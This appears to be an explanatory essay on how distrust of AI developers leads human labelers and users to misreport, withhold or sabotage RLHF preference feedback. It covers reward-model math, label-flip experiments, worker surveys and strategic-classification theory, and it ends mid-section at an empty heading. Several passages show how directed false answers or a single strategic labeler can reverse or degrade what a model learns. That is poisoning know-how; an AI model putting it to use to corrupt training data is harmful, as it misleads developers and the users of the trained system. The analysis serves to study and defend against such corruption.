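# False feedback from people who distrust the AI developer collecting it

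## What a preference learner assumes, and how misreporting breaks it

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from human feedback. An organisation shows people two outputs of a system, asks which is better, and trains the system to produce more outputs like the ones they chose. This organisation is the *collector*. Anyone who answers is a *respondent*, including ordinary users, survey participants and *labelers*, who are paid to judge outputs.

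The procedure works only if people answer honestly, and some have reasons not to. One is *distrust*, the expectation that the collector will use an answer against the respondent's interests or values. A nurse asked by a hospital to compare two AI-written discharge notes may expect the finished system to put colleagues out of work, and may deliberately pick the worse note. Survey researchers have studied false answers to sensitive questions for decades, and economists and computer scientists study people who answer strategically. Little of that work concerns distrust of an AI developer, so its results apply here only to the extent that respondents' motives are similar.

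### From comparisons to a trained system

The usual way to train on such answers is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, people make *preference comparisons*, judgments that one of two outputs is better, and the developer uses them to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs by how much people would like them. Finally, the language model writes many outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

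The recipe became standard after OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors and trained the reward model on rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Labelers then preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. So a few dozen people's answers can greatly change a system. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that the procedure fits a system to the "stated preferences" of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

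RLHF is now one of several stages of training. AI models supply much of the comparison data, at less than a cent per judgment, while a human judgment costs a dollar or more, though Lambert finds that they have not fully replaced people. Developers also collect feedback from the public by showing users two answers side by side or a thumbs-up button, and some developers train on it. The people who might distrust the developer collecting their feedback therefore include its customers as well as its contractors.

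To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*. If output A has score *a* and output B has score *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The log-odds of choosing A equal *a − b*, the gap between the two scores. Only the gap matters, since adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the odds. For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the respondent's choice. When many people compare the same two outputs, the total penalty is lowest when the model's probability for A equals the share of people who chose A. The learned gap is then ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B). If 80% choose A, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

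The formula allows for mistakes. Someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes choose B, but less often as the preference gets stronger. The formula has no term for a respondent who knows that A is better but says B. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of current practice, lists three assumptions behind the method: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the signal when people disagree. Misreporting breaks the second assumption, because the respondent has a preference but the task records something else.

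### What counts as misreporting

A *misreport* is an answer the respondent knows to differ from their own judgment or preference. That knowledge distinguishes it from other faults in the data. A labeler who misreads the question makes a random error, and one who clicks without reading has formed no judgment. Someone who faithfully reports an unusual taste is disagreeing honestly. Other people answer without a settled preference. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

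Outside attackers are a separate case because the collector never asked them anything. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online hostility to generative AI, recounts that an attacker could have corrupted 0.01% of a large image dataset by spending about $60 on expired web domains.

Distrust can also change a person's judgment itself, which is hard to distinguish from misreporting. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities changed the preferences they gave. Similarly, someone who expects a developer to misuse a persuasive system might sincerely judge the more persuasive output to be worse. The collector would see that output lose support, as it would if people were lying, even though every answer was honest.

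Distrust also differs from strategy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategic labeler as one who answers according to made-up preferences, chosen to pull the final system towards what the labeler really wants. Such a person need not distrust the collector, and counts on the collector to train on the answers. Much of the formal theory is about this labeler, and it is less informative about someone who wants the system to fail or only wants to stay out of trouble.

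Misreporting takes several forms. Respondents can invert an answer by choosing the output they think is worse. They can exaggerate, either by using the extremes of a rating scale or by choosing more consistently in two-way comparisons than their real preferences would lead them to. A person who would honestly choose one style of answer 7 times in 10 implies a gap of 0.85, but choosing it 19 times in 20 implies a gap of 2.94. Respondents can also give a safe answer, such as a tie or whatever the collector seems to want. Finally, they can withhold information, by skipping questions or leaving out what they know, or refuse to take part. Withholding and refusal are not strictly misreports, because they involve no false statement, but they come from the same motives and distort the same data.

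An episode at Meta shows several of the motives at once. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026), an economic model of workers who train AI systems, describes how the company installed software on employees' computers in April 2026 to record mouse movements, keystrokes and screen activity as training data. Meta was cutting about a tenth of its staff at the time, and many employees thought the recordings would teach AI systems to take over their jobs. More than 1,600 signed a petition asking the company to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June Meta had scaled it back. Gans and Landry point out that a worker in this position can keep working well and still obstruct the training, for instance by leaving exceptions unlabeled. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that workers are keeping expertise even from colleagues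 because they fear their companies will use it to train AI.

Labelers can fear reprisal even when their jobs are not under threat, for example when their names are attached to their answers and they are asked whether a criticism of their own government is fair. Other people want to steer the system. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport to reinforce narratives they favour, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the collector combines their answers. Protest is another motive. *Anti-AI in the Wild* mentions services that feed AI companies' web crawlers text and code with deliberate errors, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites research on "data strikes" and other coordinated efforts by users to change what an algorithm does.

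These cases establish that the motives exist and that people act on them by refusing, withholding information and planting errors. None of them shows a respondent inverting a preference comparison, so experiments must test whether people also falsify comparisons.

### How much damage a false answer does

Suppose 80% of respondents truly prefer A, and a random fifth of all respondents invert their answers. Of every 100 people, 64 prefer A and say so, and 4 prefer B but say A. The observed share is 68%, and the inferred gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still wins. In general, if a random share *e* of respondents invert their answers, A's lead over 50% is multiplied by (1 − 2*e*), which stays positive as long as fewer than half invert.

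Experiments with artificially flipped labels support this. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one setting, the trained system beat the model it started from 85.4% of the time with clean labels, 80.4% with a fifth of the labels flipped, and 69.8% with two fifths flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with three quarters of its labels randomized still scored 0.72 on a benchmark where guessing scores 0.5.

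Scattered errors still make the trained system worse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports DPO's win rate against a system trained on clean labels, where 50% would be parity. The rate was 45.9% with a tenth of the labels flipped and 34.5% with three tenths flipped. Flips confined to one subject can also change the order of a system's priorities. If the 80% above concerned a politically sensitive question and 70% of people honestly preferred some point of style, the true gaps would be 1.39 for the sensitive question and 0.85 for the style. The inversions would reduce the first gap to 0.75, below the gap for style.

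Now suppose 55% truly prefer A, and a fifth of them report B while everyone else is honest. A's reported share falls to 44%, the gap goes from 0.20 to −0.24, and the reward model scores B above A. Here 11 respondents in 100 lied, compared with 20 in the earlier case. The result still reversed because A's true majority was small and every liar reported B, so no lies cancelled out. When all the lies favor the minority option, they reverse the majority if the liars outnumber its margin over one half, which here is 5 people in 100.

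| What respondents do | Truly prefer A | Observed share for A | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of everyone inverts | 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| The same number lie, all of them A's supporters | 80% | 60% | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| A random fifth of everyone inverts | 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| A fifth of A's supporters report B | 55% | 44% | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| A fifth of A's supporters do not answer | 55% | 49.4% | 0.20 | −0.02 |

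When someone prefers A, withholding their answer does less harm than lying, because a missing answer takes one vote from A while a false one also adds a vote to B. Missing answers can still change the result if the vote is close.

Directed misreporting therefore does more damage than scattered misreporting, so a collector can't judge the damage from the fraction of false answers alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an extreme case. Under one existing method for combining labelers' preferences, a single strategic labeler can make the resulting system almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. They constructed this worst case for the proof, and it doesn't estimate typical harm.

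Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias. A shared grievance against the collector would make that rule false by pushing many people's answers in the same direction. But bias in the answers doesn't prove that people are lying, because honest errors can also lean one way. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because those annotators had tended to rate content as less harmful.

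### Why the answers alone cannot expose a lie

An honest respondent who prefers A to B by a gap *d* chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A liar with the same preference, who always reports the opposite of their honest choice, therefore chooses A with probability 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 1 / (1 + e^d). An honest respondent who prefers B by the same gap also chooses A with that probability. The liar's answers and this respondent's answers follow the same distribution, so collecting more of them does not help to tell the two apart. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains as whether unlimited data from a model would be enough to recover what generated it.

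Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, a person's preferences and the decision rule that turns preferences into actions. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, and some absurd pairs are simpler still. They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions that observation cannot supply. Their subject was human irrationality, but a consistent liar fits the same scheme, as a person with ordinary preferences and a reversed rule for reporting them.

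The same difficulty arises for a whole group. Let *p* be the share who truly prefer A, *d* the share of those who report B, and *e* the share of B's supporters who report A. The collector observes

share reporting A = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*e*,

which is one number with three unknowns behind it. An observed 44% fits a population in which 44% prefer A and nobody lies. It fits 55% with a fifth of A's supporters lying, and 80% with 45% of them lying. If instead a fifth of B's supporters report A, it fits a true share of 30%.

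Real liars are seldom perfectly consistent, and someone who lies on only some questions may leave statistical traces. Identifying those traces as lies still requires an assumption about how honest people answer. Every remedy needs either an assumption or a measurement from outside the answers. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues for assumptions, on the grounds that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, but behaviour combined with knowledge of how people depart from rationality does. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) offers an example of a measurement. After stating a probability, a person chooses between two specially built lotteries, and the choice reveals whether the stated probability is above or below the one they believe.

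A wrong assumption about how many people lied can do as much harm as the lies it was meant to correct. If a collector assumes that a fifth of A's supporters lied when nobody did, the correction turns an honest 56% majority for B into a 55% majority for A.

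## Checking whether people change their answers when an AI learns from them

An experimenter can't tell from the answers alone who is lying, but can test whether people change their answers when they know an AI will learn from them. The experimenter divides people into two groups at random, tells one group that an AI will learn from their choices, tells the other nothing, and compares the average answers. Random division makes the groups alike in what they really prefer, so a difference too large for chance must come from the message. The effect depends heavily on what the message says, and most of the experiments below told people only that an AI was learning from them, without giving them a reason to distrust the organisation behind it.

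### Bargaining while an AI learns

The longest series of such experiments uses the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

For *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 213. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, half from a partner labelled as an AI and half from one labelled as another participant. The researchers told 110 of the players that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a second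 session within a few weeks. As a reminder, these players saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

Players who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike. The reported test statistics imply a modest gap of roughly 0.36 standard deviations in how often people accepted unfair offers. Turning down $3 cost a player at most 15 cents, because only one randomly drawn round counted for payment and it paid 5% of the player's share.

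The second session would pay 15%, so these players might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones later. A second experiment removed that motive for some players. Of 335 people, 127 trained an AI that they expected to meet, 107 trained one that only other people would meet, and 101 trained nothing. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers found no difference between the two training groups, so expected profit can't be the whole explanation. Both groups also rejected somewhat more of the fair offers, apparently those at $4. Treiman and colleagues mention that players may have trained the AI to treat strangers fairly in the hope that strangers were doing the same for them, but they did not test this. They also note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might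 shrink if a rejection cost more than a few cents.

Whether these players misreported depends on what the collector wanted to know. A player who rejects an offer has made a real decision, not a false statement. The training groups supply the wrong data for modeling how people bargain when nothing is learning from them, but they may supply better data than the control group on how people think an AI ought to bargain. Labelers face the same ambiguity when they compare two chatbot answers, since the answer they enjoy more may not be the one they want the system to imitate. Clearer instructions would remove some apparent misreports, because those come from this ambiguity and not from dishonesty.

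The players also had to guess how the AI would learn, because the researchers did not tell them. Rejections would lead an AI to offer more if it learned which offers people accept, but an AI that learned to copy the responder would only become more likely to reject offers itself.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies that used the same game and looked at what happens after the training stops. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again rejected more unfair offers when they thought an AI was learning, whether or not they stood to benefit. When the researchers invited them back and told them that their new choices would not train anything, those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers,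 which the researchers interpret as a habit. A collector who pauses training to get an undistorted baseline should therefore ask new people, because earlier respondents may keep answering as they did during training.

The studies did not ask people why they changed their answers. Kool told the university that players may not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out" by following a natural urge to reject a bad offer.

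Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this in three experiments by reversing the AI's role. Participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. A player who wanted only money should accept low offers, because accepting pays now and teaches the AI to accept low offers later. Players training an AI rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on calculation. The design can't rule out that some players thought it through and valued fairness above the money, since they would reject the same offers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that respondents calculate like the strategic labeler of Kleine Buening and colleagues. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), however, did find that music listeners adapted their behaviour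 to what they knew of an algorithm.

Real users usually learn about AI training from a consent notice, which they may not read. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) varied whether participants could opt into training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed notice led to about the same reading times and the same changes in behavior as a brief one.

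The researchers conclude that disclosure changes behaviour only in people who engage with it. But participants chose whether to read the notice, and people who read such notices may also be more likely to reject unfair offers. Random assignment to a compulsory notice would separate the two explanations. The 2023 experiments come close to that, because their reminder appeared in every round and nobody could skip it. Since most people do skip notices, ordinary chatbot users may change their behaviour less than the participants in those experiments did. The feedback would then come from a mix of people who are consciously teaching the system and people who have forgotten that it learns.

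Feedback can also shift without any disclosure or ulterior motive. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog to walk to a target. They first watched the dog perform badly, passably or well, and then rated its next step on a scale from −50 to 50. The ratings tended to be positive if the dog had performed badly and negative otherwise, because people were rating improvement. A collector who assumed that each rating described only the step would misinterpret the feedback.

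Treiman and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal in which people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when they reported to a machine rather than a human. Such cheating is closer to misreporting than anything in the bargaining games, but the study concerns who receives a report, not what the recipient will do with it.

### What workers say they would hold back

Workers have more reason than ultimatum-game players to worry about how a collector will use what they provide. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested whether that worry affects what workers share. In early 2025 they surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific and showed each one of two animated videos, about two minutes long. Both videos described AI systems that handle customer calls, file expense reports and make slides, and both warned that AI might be able to replicate some of the viewer's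 work. Only the treatment video explained that such systems can learn from recordings of people doing those tasks, so the treatment changed only whether workers connected the threat to their jobs with the data they produce.

Workers who were shown the explanation correctly answered an average of 1.5 out of three questions about how developers use experienced workers' data, compared with 1.0 in the control group. They were also more likely to say they would be unwilling to record a demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail or accept more monitoring.

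The researchers combined these answers with two more, about work-related information in personal messages and in personal AI accounts, to form an index of withholding. The index was 35% higher among treated workers, relative to the control group's level. About 60% of workers said they had such private information, and among them the treatment reduced willingness to share any of it by 6.38%.

These are all statements about what people would do if an employer asked. The survey also asked how people would work under surveillance. Treated workers scored 19% higher on an index of sandbagging (slowing down, doing worse work or avoiding monitored systems), but the difference was not statistically significant.

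Cullen and colleagues then moved from stated intentions to a decision with consequences. Everyone in the sample earned money by answering surveys on Prolific, so an AI that could imitate survey-takers would threaten part of their income. The researchers described a project to build one and asked permission to use the answers people had just given. The great majority of both groups agreed, and the treatment lowered agreement by about 3%, a marginally significant effect. The researchers also asked what people would charge for a 100-minute survey to train the AI. Treated workers wanted $13 (25%) more, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers said they might use other people's data if the price was too high, the difference fell to $4 (10%).

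The video had a large effect on hypothetical sharing with an employer and a small one on real permission to use existing data. The two are hard to compare because the second decision involved academic researchers and a side income. Even so, the 35% should not be taken as a forecast of how much knowledge workers will withhold, since the survey's real decision gives little support for so large an effect. Contaminating data is one form of withholding in the paper's bargaining model, but the survey measured only what people would share and how they would work, and did not check whether the knowledge they agreed to share was accurate.

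Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. Participants described what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned this into reusable instructions, which the participants could correct. The researchers then asked one group whether an organisation could store the material for reuse by AI systems, and asked the other group the same about reuse by human professionals. Thirty of 31 people (96.8%) agreed to reuse by humans, and 23 of 30 (76.7%) agreed to reuse by AI.

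The difference between seven refusals and one is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for agreement to AI reuse runs from 59% to 88%. The results were broadly similar when the researchers asked about adding the material to what they described as an actual repository, which makes them stronger evidence than a stated intention.

Distrust of the organisation may not explain all the refusals. Participants worried about losing control and being replaced, but also about an AI applying their advice without understanding the context. Someone could have that last worry about the system's competence even if they trusted their employer completely. The study also could not detect falsification. Most participants did not seem to realise during the task that the study was about sharing knowledge with AI, so they had no reason to write misleading material.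 They could only grant or refuse permission afterwards.

Refusing to share expertise can also mean withholding preference data. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe a customer-support worker who replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with a better one. The company now has two replies and knows which is better, so it can use them as a preference comparison. A worker who expects this to be used against them can leave the bad reply as it is, or solve the customer's problem by phone. Ekelhart and colleagues note that such behaviour is limited where AI tools organise the work, because withholding may mean giving up the tools.

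A large consulting firm is running an experiment with its employees from July 2026 to July 2027 that may provide evidence from real jobs. Cullen registered the experiment in *Creating AI Coworkers*. Employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a random half receive credit through recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities. The experiment should show whether these rewards encourage people to contribute, but it doesn't vary how much employees trust the firm.

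### What data workers and employees admit

Some labelers expect their work to do harm. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and partners including TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Many also worried about the systems' effects on society, with 74% concerned about disinformation, 54% about surveillance and 47% about the suppression of free speech.

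These beliefs amount to distrust, but it is less certain how common they are. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to fill it in.

Workers who expect harm also don't necessarily give false ratings. Many of the same workers took pride in their work and complained that unclear standards kept them from doing it well. Half found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time allowed was too short. One worker described having five minutes to decide whether a video that might last three hours broke the rules. Workers given so little time will produce bad labels even if they trust the company.

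Polls of ordinary employees have produced more alarming headlines. Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in the US and Europe between December 2025 and January 2026. Among the employees, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, including 44% of those in Generation Z. Fortune (2026) presented the result as a sign that workers had become an obstacle to adopting AI.

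"Sabotage" here covers very different acts. Writer's examples are entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. Someone who pastes a confidential report into an unapproved chatbot is breaking a rule but may well be enthusiastic about AI. In an earlier edition of the poll, described in Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*, 31% of staff admitted to something the pollsters classed as sabotage, but only about one in ten had deliberately lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance metrics or refused to use AI.

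Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports that 30% of those who admitted sabotage in the 2026 poll gave fear of losing their job to AI as the main reason. That is about 9% of all employees surveyed.

Even this 9% is not an estimate of false feedback, because the poll concerned a company's use of AI, and an employer that buys an AI tool is often not the organisation that trains it. The item on Lichtenberg's list closest to false labelling is deliberately doing poor work to make AI look ineffective, which could mislead a company about how well the tool performs. Employees had to be using generative AI at work to take part, so the sample also excluded anyone who had refused it completely. Writer has a commercial interest in the subject too, since it sells software for controlling how employees use AI.

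A separate poll of 1,005 US workers, which the company Software Finder ran in June 2026 and Lichtenberg also reports, does record deliberate deception. In it, 13% said they had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. This would distort a company's usage statistics and mislead a developer who took frequent use as a sign of satisfaction. But the workers were hiding something from their managers, not judging the quality of an output.

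### Contractors who spoiled the data

Labelers can also corrupt the data without meaning to. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were fired for having an AI do the work. One contractor told Cox that people did it "all the time". Another, who had been fired, had used AI for "a little boost" and did not enjoy the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone it finds doing this.

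As a result, some of the judgments OpenAI pays for as human ones come from a model. The dismissed contractor cited boredom and convenience, and someone who fully trusted OpenAI could have done the same. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, which are better at revealing model use than deliberately false answers. A labeler who reads both outputs carefully and then chooses the worse one takes a normal amount of time and need not write anything unusual.

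Cox found one labeler, a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies, who said they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. At other times, they said, they paid no attention and chose at random. Unlike in the protest at Meta, a respondent here admits to inverting preference comparisons. This is one anonymous person's account of their own behaviour, so it doesn't show how many others do the same.

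The contractor doubted that their false answers made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too, and simple arithmetic supports this. If the contractor divides their answers equally between random choices and deliberate inversions, they pick the better output about a quarter of the time. Suppose 80% of other labelers choose the better output. If one labeler in 100 behaves like the contractor, the better output's overall share falls to about 79.5%.

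Large groups can do far more. Treiman and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours.

### Separating distrust from other causes

The evidence differs in what people did and in how well it identifies the cause.

| Source | What differed between groups | What people did | Bearing on distrust |
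|---|---|---|---|
| Treiman and colleagues, 2023 | Whether an AI would learn from their choices | Rejected more unfair offers | None needed: players had no reason to distrust the researchers |
| Cullen and colleagues | Whether a video linked workers' data to AI that copies their skills | Said they would share less, and slightly fewer gave permission | Close: the video gave a reason to expect harm |
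| Song and colleagues | Whether AI or humans would reuse the material | More refused permission for AI | Mixed with doubts about the AI's competence |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | No experimental groups | Said they expected harm | Shows distrust, but not its effect on ratings |
| Writer | No experimental groups | Admitted breaking or resisting AI policy | Some fear of job loss, but no feedback measured |
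| Cox's fourth contractor | No experimental groups | Admitted choosing the worst outputs | Hostile to the training, but a single account |

The strongest experimental evidence is that people change their answers when an AI learns from them, but the people in those experiments had no quarrel with the collector. There is some evidence that people with a reason to worry withhold information, though much of it is only what they said they would do. The only evidence of falsified comparisons is the contractor's account. None of these experiments varied trust in the collector and then measured whether the feedback was true.

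Cullen and colleagues come closest to meeting the first requirement, because their treatment gave workers a reason to expect that the data they produce could be used against them. But the video was about AI in general, not the viewer's own employer, so it may have worked by teaching people something new about the technology without changing their opinion of anyone. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied a different threat, comparing how 610 people responded to known and uncertain risks of their personal data being leaked. They measured whether people adopted a personalised AI service, so the experiment tests people's willingness to share data but not whether the data they share is truthful.

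An experiment could isolate the effect of distrust by keeping the questions, pay and AI the same for everyone and varying only what people believe about the developer collecting the feedback. For instance, it could randomly choose who reads a true report that the developer broke an earlier promise about how it would use feedback. Distrust can also change honest judgments, so some comparisons would need one plainly better output, such as a correct sum paired with a wrong one. The broken promise should not make a wrong sum look right, so if people who read the report choose the wrong sum more often, they are probably lying or have stopped trying. If they choose the wrong sum more often than they would by guessing at random, on pairs where others rarely choose it, that would point to lying.

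Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that honest people choose the better output 90% of the time, and that distrust leads one person in 20 to invert every answer. The share choosing the better output then falls to 86%. If each person makes one comparison, a standard statistical test needs about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The whole sample in *Labor as Capital* would fill just one of the two groups. Fewer people would be needed if each made many comparisons, because someone who inverts every answer would get nearly all of them wrong and stand out from someone who makes occasional mistakes.

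## Predicting which way answers will be shaded

False answers do the most damage when they all lean the same way, so a collector who suspects misreporting also needs to predict its direction. One way is to ask what a person would gain and lose by answering falsely. The best-developed such theory is *strategic classification*, the study of classifiers whose subjects change the information the classifier receives about them to get a better result.

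### A pass mark that people can see

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which an institution, called Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A person, called Contestant, reads the rule and may then pay to change the information the rule uses. For example, a school might learn that pupils from homes with many books do well, and start counting applicants' books. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chances.

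Jury wants to judge people as they were before they changed anything. If the rule would reject Contestant, Contestant looks for the easiest change that would get them accepted, and makes it if acceptance is worth the effort.

Suppose a test should pass people whose true score is at least 60, and the pass mark is 60. Passing is worth 1, and faking each extra point subtracts 0.1. Someone with a true score of 55 has to fake five points and comes out 0.5 ahead. Someone with a true score of 45 would have to fake 15 points and end up 0.5 behind, so they don't try. The break-even score is 50. If people who would just break even also fake the points they need, everyone with a true score of at least 50 passes, including those below 60, who should fail.

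Jury can fix this by raising the mark to 70. Reaching it is then worthwhile only for people with a true score of 60 or more, so the right group passes. But someone with a true score of 65 must give up 0.5 to pass a test they deserved to pass with their true score.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of cost functions: when an institution makes its rule more accurate by allowing for gaming, the average burden on qualified people rises. In the example, if true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a pass mark of 60 wrongly passes 10% of people and puts no burden on qualified people. A mark of 65 wrongly passes 5%, and the average burden on qualified people is about 0.03. With a mark of 70, nobody is wrongly passed or failed, and the average burden is 0.125.

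Milli and colleagues also show that the burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups. If some people have to pay 0.2 a point, a pass mark of 70 shuts out those whose true scores are between 60 and 65. Similarly, if a collector discounts all extreme ratings because some people exaggerate, honest people with strong views have to exaggerate too to keep their influence.

To set the right cutoff, Jury has to know how hard faking is, though a rough idea may be enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and a very inaccurate estimate of how hard faking was for the spammers.

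### From pass marks to feedback

Feedback differs from a test in two ways. Contestant changes facts about themselves to affect a decision about themselves, while a respondent's answers shape a system that many people will use. Jury also learns its rule from examples with honest labels, whereas respondents supply the labels. Still, a respondent can weigh gain against cost in the same way. A false answer pays when

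value of moving the system one step × number of steps the answer moves it > cost of the false answer.

Suppose a developer averages ratings from 1,000 people, and one labeler would pay $100 to move the average by a point. Shifting their own rating by a point moves the average by a thousandth of a point, which is worth 10 cents to them. If the developer dismisses labelers it catches lying, and dismissal would cost this labeler $500, lying is not worthwhile once it adds more than 1 in 5,000 to their chance of dismissal.

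People who calculate like this should rarely lie to steer a system that learns from a large crowd. They have more reason to lie if only a few people supply the answers, or if they can coordinate with others. Other motives don't depend on influence. A safe-looking answer protects someone who fears reprisal, however many other people respond. Someone who lies out of anger may find it satisfying even if nothing changes. The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst outputs doubted that it made much difference, but did it anyway.

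Different motives should therefore shade answers in different directions.

**People who try to steer the result will exaggerate.** Suppose five people rate an output from 0 to 100 and the developer averages the ratings. One of them thinks it deserves 60 and expects the other four to average 40. An honest rating would bring the average to 44, but a rating of 100 would bring it to 52, which is closer to 60. If they expected the others to average 60, they would have no reason to exaggerate. Exaggeration should therefore be most common when people expect others to disagree with them. People can't exaggerate in a single choice between two outputs, because an honest vote already has as much influence as a vote can have.

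**Fear leads to safe answers.** A frightened respondent shades their answers towards what they think the collector, their employer or their government wants to hear. This should happen mainly on sensitive questions, and mainly when someone could trace the answers back to the respondent.

**People who expect accurate data to harm them withhold it when they can easily do so.** A worker who thinks any good answer will help replace them can protect themselves by withholding it or falsifying it. Withholding is safer if the collector can check answers. A chatbot user can ignore the feedback button without penalty, but a paid labeler has to submit something. The same suspicion might therefore produce missing answers from users and false or careless ones from labelers.

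| What the respondent wants | Likely answer | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| To pull the system towards their own view | Exaggerated, in the direction of their real opinion | Contested questions, few respondents or a coordinated group |
| To avoid punishment | Whatever seems acceptable | Sensitive questions with traceable answers |
| To keep useful knowledge from the collector | None, or as little as possible | Voluntary feedback |
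| To make the system fail | The output they think is worse | Judgments that nobody can check |

These predictions are deductions from the model, and a person can have several motives at once. An employee who dislikes a system and also fears their manager may praise it under their own name but criticize it too harshly when anonymous, in which case anonymity would replace one distortion with another.

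### When the system keeps learning

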